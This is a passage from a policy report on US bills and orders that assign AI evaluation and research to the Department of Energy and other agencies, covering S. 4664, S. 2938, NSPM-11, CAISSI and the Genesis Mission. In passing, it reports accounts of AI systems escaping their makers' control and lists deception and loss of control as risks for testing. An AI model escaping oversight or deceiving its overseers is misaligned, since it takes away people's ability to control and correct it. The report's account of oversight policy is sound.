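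The bill defined "frontier AI" as the unexplored leading edge of AI research, including models that exceed the abilities of "the most advanced existing models". That standard rises as the technology improves. But the definition also included every model with more than a trillion parameters, a fixed threshold, so a large model would have remained "frontier AI" even after it became outdated. A smaller model could qualify only under the vaguer part of the definition.

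Neither term appears in section 4(c), which refers simply to AI systems. The sponsors had written a description of a dangerous model but did not use it to decide which models DOE should test first.

### Who tests for these dangers in late 2026

Three months after the bill was introduced, President Biden gave DOE much of the nuclear part of this work through a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, without waiting for Congress. The memorandum put the NNSA in charge of the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. It also gave DOE a coordinating role on chemical and biological threats, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). The NNSA's Wendin Smith told Axios in November 2024 that the agency was "uniquely situated" for such evaluations (Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether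 AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024)).

Trump rescinded that memorandum on 5 June 2026. The public text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not restate the NNSA's leading role. It gives DOE other work, such as helping companies protect their AI from theft, possibly with joint red-team exercises. DOE must also develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, its programme of AI for science. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, which could assign nuclear testing of AI to the NNSA again. The agency still has the expertise and experience, but no public presidential order now names it as the lead. In July, members of both parties introduced a House bill that would require the NNSA to set up a nuclear evaluation programme for AI, according to ExchangeMonitor (2026).

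For cyber risk, the NSA now has the main role. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a secret benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing and does not mention DOE.

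Officials finished the framework for this voluntary testing in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The paper recommends independent assessors from federally funded research centres. The same objection applies to section 4(c), under which DOE would have written the taxonomy and carried out the evaluations.

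A small centre in the Commerce Department does broader testing. In May 2026 more large companies agreed to share models with it for checks on cybersecurity, misuse and national security, although officials cannot use the arrangement to block a release (Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*). The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, a third of what the introduced bill guaranteed to a single DOE research centre. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some of its work with companies still becomes public, such as DualChem, a benchmark intended to help agencies judge the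 chemical risks of AI models, which Scale AI released in October through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

Deception and unwanted autonomy have the weakest federal coverage. Neither of Trump's June documents publicly assigns an agency to test private companies' models for either risk. NSPM-11 requires AI to be "steerable, and controllable", but only when national security agencies adopt it. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News reported that his administration has not explained how it will check that they comply.

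### A stronger bill for the same department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory evaluation in September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would also assign the work to DOE, but with powers that section 4(c) did not provide. Blumenthal argued that AI companies had "rushed to market with products that are unsafe", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

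| | Section 4(c) of S. 4664 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Code, training data and model parameters | Only by agreement | On DOE's request |
| Systems covered | AI systems relevant to DOE's missions | Systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Penalty for refusing | None | At least $1 million a day and a ban on deployment |
| Power to block a model because it did badly in tests | None | None |
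| First deadline | None for the taxonomy | Programme established within 90 days |
| Money | No separate sum | No sum authorized |
| Expiry | None | After seven years, unless Congress renews it |

The ban on deployment applies only to developers that refuse to take part or withhold information, so a company that cooperated fully could still release its model after poor test results. DOE would give the developer a formal report. Within 360 days of enactment, it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. It would also have to develop options, up to and including nationalization, for preventing or managing AI that surpasses humans in most tasks.

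Hawley and Blumenthal included deception and loss of control, which resemble the last two risks in Manchin and Murkowski's original list. They also included damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets, on which DOE has no special expertise. Their bill refers to "weaponization" in general but never mentions nuclear weapons, which DOE has the strongest claim to test for. Their threshold, based on the computing used in training, could go out of date, as could the trillion-parameter line. The secretary could propose a new threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

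Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme", because DOE could demand information under threat of a fine, and predicts that it would grow into full regulation. The fines make that description fair, and the required plan for permanent oversight makes the prediction plausible. The lack of funding is a more immediate weakness, because DOE would have to use its existing budget to test every system above the threshold, in secure conditions and against skilled attackers.

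The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

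## How the bill was rewritten, lapsed and was overtaken

Manchin held a hearing on the bill on 12 September 2024, after it had been in committee for two months. The hearing also covered two other computing bills, one to renew DOE's quantum research and one to establish a centre where government and industry would analyse cyberattacks on the energy system. Fu spoke for DOE, Gleason for Oak Ridge and Kaushik as an outside analyst. Charles McMillan, a former director of Los Alamos, was also due to testify but had died in a car accident the week before. Fu said McMillan had recently come out of retirement to work on DOE's AI initiative.

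### What the witnesses wanted

DOE wanted its own AI capability. In her written testimony, Fu argued that the government "cannot rely on external actors" to protect its energy supply, scientific leadership and nuclear deterrent. She said FASST would also give the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute an independent way to detect sudden jumps in what models could do. To show that DOE could build large machines efficiently, she said its first exascale computers used less than 20 megawatts, a tenth of what experts had projected. She did not estimate FASST's cost.

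Gleason and Kaushik were more concerned about the supply of scientists. Gleason wanted more Americans to study science and said that recruiting them at college was "almost too late", so Oak Ridge was sending its scientists to mentor children in local schools. Kaushik said that 59% of top-tier AI researchers worked in the United States, but only about a fifth of those had earned their first degree there. He cited a study in which more than half of the AI PhD graduates who left the country blamed its immigration system. Neither version of the bill dealt with immigration, although immigration rules would have affected how easily DOE could find 500 new researchers.

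Barrasso returned to the espionage concerns he had raised in 2023. He said the contractor MITRE had produced an unclassified study of counterintelligence at the laboratories, as Congress required, but the secretary of energy had then classified it. He said DOE had also reassigned its counterintelligence chief without explanation. He asked why DOE still worked with researchers at the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of Chinese universities with close military ties. Fu replied that DOE, as an agency, had no ongoing bilateral cooperation with them, which left open whether individual laboratory scientists did. Kaushik thought nobody paid with public money should work with these universities.

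Manchin was already preparing a response. According to the hearing record of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, he and Barrasso had worked for several months with members of the Intelligence Committee on tighter security for the laboratories. He called the result a "scalpel approach" and expected to put it in that year's defence authorization act. Two months later, a section on the same subject appeared in the AI bill.

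### The committee vote

The committee voted on 19 November, at its last business meeting of that Congress. It had probably planned to vote earlier, because the prepared remarks in its *Opening Statement* (2024) are dated 26 September. Manchin said he was "particularly proud" of the AI bill, but it was one of 75 measures the committee cleared that day, according to the committee's *Energy and Natural Resources Committee Clears Record Amount of Pending Legislation* (2024). The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024) lists S. 4664 as approved with a full replacement text but gives no vote count.

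Manchin reported the bill to the full Senate on 21 November, and it went onto the calendar of bills awaiting action. The legislation tracker LegiList records that he reported it "without written report". A committee's written report normally explains its amendments and includes a cost estimate, so other senators received a substantially changed bill without the usual explanation.

### The money comes out

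The biggest change was to the bill's funding. The reported text no longer authorized $2.4 billion a year, guaranteed each research centre at least $30 million, or reserved 10% of the money for education and training. It also dropped the rule that centres would be funded for five to seven years, with a possible renewal. DOE's duties stayed almost intact, and it would still have had to establish at least eight centres and hire at least 500 researchers.

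The sponsors, Manchin and Murkowski, made these cuts themselves. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, which they drafted for the committee, already had no sums for the AI programme. The two senators may have removed the money to win support from other members, but neither the amendment nor Manchin's remarks at the meeting give a reason.

Manchin did talk that day about the national debt, which had passed $35 trillion that summer. He said he would not let bills that cost the government money advance without savings to pay for them. He was speaking about several bills and did not name this one, so his remarks do not establish that the debt was the reason for the cuts. Deleting the $2.4 billion authorization would not directly have saved anything, though it would have made the bill look much cheaper to a senator worried about spending.

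Congress could still have funded the programme without a stated sum, and DOE's quantum research is a precedent. Fu told the committee that the 2018 law behind that research had authorized money only through 2023, yet Congress had continued to provide enough for the five quantum centres. Those centres cost $575 million over five years, an average of $23 million a year each. At the same rate, eight AI centres would have cost $184 million a year, less than the $240 million that the introduced text guaranteed them.

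The quantum centres had an advantage, though, because they were already operating when their authorization ran out, and their staff and partners in 24 states would have noticed if they closed. The AI centres had not been set up, so their supporters would have had to persuade the appropriations committees to start funding them without citing an amount authorized in law.

Removing the minimums meant that fixed payments to centres could no longer crowd out computers and data under a small budget. The reported text let DOE divide whatever it received as it saw fit. But each centre still had to plan up to seven years of research, now with no assurance about its funding in any year.

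### A larger role for energy research

Manchin and Murkowski also strengthened the role of DOE's energy offices in a programme that had grown out of the department's science and weapons laboratories. The Senate's reported text would have directed the secretary to try to ensure that at least one centre concentrated on applied energy, meaning the work of DOE's renewable, fossil and nuclear energy offices. The secretary would also have had to consider geographic diversity when choosing laboratories. Both instructions applied only "to the maximum extent practicable", so neither guaranteed a centre to any office or region. The sponsors added applied energy to the purposes of the foundation models as well.

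Several smaller changes encouraged DOE to share what it built and reuse what others had. DOE would have had to buy computers that could work with other systems, and to consider using existing public and private resources before creating its own. It would have given other federal agencies the code and training data for its permitting tools, including the environmental documents in that data, so that they could adapt the tools to their own reviews. The sponsors also added synthetic data, which comes from simulations or other models, to the training data DOE was to collect.

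The report on data centres would have covered the new danger that someone might manipulate them to disrupt the power supply. A large data centre can draw as much electricity as a town, so an attacker who switched several on or off together might destabilize the grid without attacking a power station.

### Foreign visitors to the laboratories

The most substantial addition was section 9, on foreign visitors and "assignees" (outside researchers working at a laboratory). It applied to people from countries that US intelligence agencies had described in their 2024 threat assessment as directly threatening national security through "competitive behavior". The sponsors said that about 40,000 foreign citizens, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, had received access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology in fiscal year 2023.

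DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence would have written a policy for assessing the risk these people posed. It would have had to advise a laboratory whenever it had information that a visitor was a counterintelligence risk, or reason to believe that a visitor who did not work for a foreign spy service was gathering information for a foreign adversary. Where appropriate, it would have recommended ways to reduce the risk, such as limiting what the visitor could see.

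The laboratory could have ignored this advice, but the secretary would have reported to Congress every three months on how many such visitors each laboratory admitted, how often the office gave advice, and how often a laboratory acted against it. A director would have known that any of fourteen congressional committees might ask why the laboratory had rejected the office's advice. This fits Manchin's description of a scalpel, since it would have left the laboratories open to foreign scientists while making it uncomfortable to disregard a specific warning.

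The section did not cover foreign nationals employed by DOE or by the contractors that run the laboratories, even though employees usually have longer and deeper access than visitors. It also did little about joint projects with companies, which Kaushik had identified at the hearing as poorly protected.

In the reported text, only Section 9 authorized money, "such sums as may be necessary" for fiscal years 2024 through 2032. Fiscal year 2024 had ended seven weeks before the committee voted, so the sponsors had probably taken the section from an earlier draft, perhaps the compromise that Manchin described in September.

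### A smaller bill in the House

Representatives Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a House counterpart on 18 September 2024. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or H.R. 9671, would have authorized $300 million a year for fiscal years 2025 through 2030, an eighth of the annual sum Manchin and Murkowski had first proposed. The six-year total of $1.8 billion was about the cost of the Exascale Computing Project.

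| | S. 4664, introduced text | S. 4664, reported text | H.R. 9671, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for the AI programme | $2.4 billion a year for five years | No stated sum | $300 million a year for six years |
| Research centres | At least eight, all in National Laboratories | At least eight, all in National Laboratories | At least two institutes |
| Minimum per centre | $30 million a year | None | None |
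| Share for education and training | At least 10% | None | None |
| New researchers | At least 500 | At least 500 | Optional, with no number |
| Specific AI risks listed | Seven | Nine | None |
| Review of foreign visitors | None | Yes | None |

Williams and Bonamici proposed to expand DOE's existing AI programme under section 5501 of the 2021 defence act, and they did not use the name FASST. Their programme would have given research grants to universities, companies, nonprofits and state agencies as well as to the National Laboratories. The Senate bill also called for outside partners, but it put the laboratories in charge of every centre.

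The House sponsors paid closer attention to overlap with other agencies, which had worried Manchin at the September hearing. DOE would have had to coordinate its shared computers and datasets with the National Science Foundation and avoid unnecessary duplication. It would also have built at least one testbed for data centres that use less energy or can adjust their demand to suit the grid. DOE's report on data centres would have compared the cost, reliability and emissions of possible power sources, from natural gas to nuclear and geothermal energy.

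Williams and Bonamici's bill, H.R. 9671, was weaker on dangerous AI than either Senate text. It would have required DOE to write a taxonomy of risks and research ways to reduce them, but it did not specify any risks or require a programme to evaluate AI systems. It also omitted the rule on grid connections and the permanent office for emerging technology.

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology amended the House bill and approved it by voice vote on 25 September, a week after its introduction. If the Senate committee had met the next day, as it apparently intended, both bills would have been ready for their full chambers more than three months before the Congress ended.

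### Why neither bill passed

When the Senate bill reached the calendar on 21 November, the Congress had six weeks left, including Thanksgiving and Christmas. By then the House and Senate bills differed on funding, the number of centres and the treatment of foreign visitors. Neither chamber voted on its bill. FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists the committee vote as the last action on the House bill, and LegiList shows no action on the Senate bill after it went on the calendar.

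The most realistic route to passage was a year-end package of many bills. Manchin told reporters after the November meeting that it would be hard to fit a package into the Senate's crowded agenda and to offset the cost of some of the measures, according to E&E News' *Senators look to pass offshore energy, wildfire bills*. Even if a package had passed, it might not have included the AI bill. In his remarks to the committee, Manchin described a package of public lands, forestry and water bills and mentioned the three computing bills separately.

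Both bills died when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Manchin, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate the same day. Anyone who wanted to revive S. 4664 would have had to reintroduce it under a new number, without the chairman who had promoted it. The bill appears to have run out of time, as the available record shows no decision by either chamber to reject it.

The reported text of the bill still cited President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as a basis for DOE's role in AI. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

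### The Genesis Mission

Six months after the bill lapsed, Congress funded part of what the laboratories wanted. Section 50404 of the budget law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025 gave DOE $150 million for AI, available until the end of September 2026. The laboratories were to work with companies to prepare DOE's scientific data for training, and to begin work on "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. These tasks correspond to the data and model components of FASST. The money was a sixteenth of one year's funding under the bill as introduced, but it was an appropriation, so DOE could spend it without another law.

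Trump adopted a much broader plan on 24 November 2025, in the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, as Stevens had when arguing for FASST in 2023. The order told the secretary of energy to build a single platform from the laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, scientific datasets and AI models. The secretary had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific and technological challenges, and 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one.

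All four components of FASST have close counterparts in this order. DOE is to gather data, provide computing, develop foundation models for science and apply them to specific problems. The order also covers robotic laboratories, which were among the shared resources in S. 4664. But it does not require eight research centres or 500 new researchers, and it has no equivalent of the bill's programme to evaluate dangerous AI capabilities. It also depends on Congress for money, since a president cannot appropriate funds by executive order.

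The Genesis Mission more likely resembles the bill because both drew on ideas from the laboratories than because it was based on the bill. The laboratories' 2023 report had proposed most of these ideas before Manchin and Murkowski wrote the bill, and neither the budget law nor the order mentions S. 4664 or FASST. Hoisie's presentation shows that laboratory staff were still revising their plans for FASST in January 2025, after the bill had lapsed.

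A later president could cancel the Genesis Mission, the same legal weakness the senators had hoped to correct in 2024. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the mission, has called for a bipartisan law to support it, and a House bill, H.R. 6360, would write the mission into law. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.
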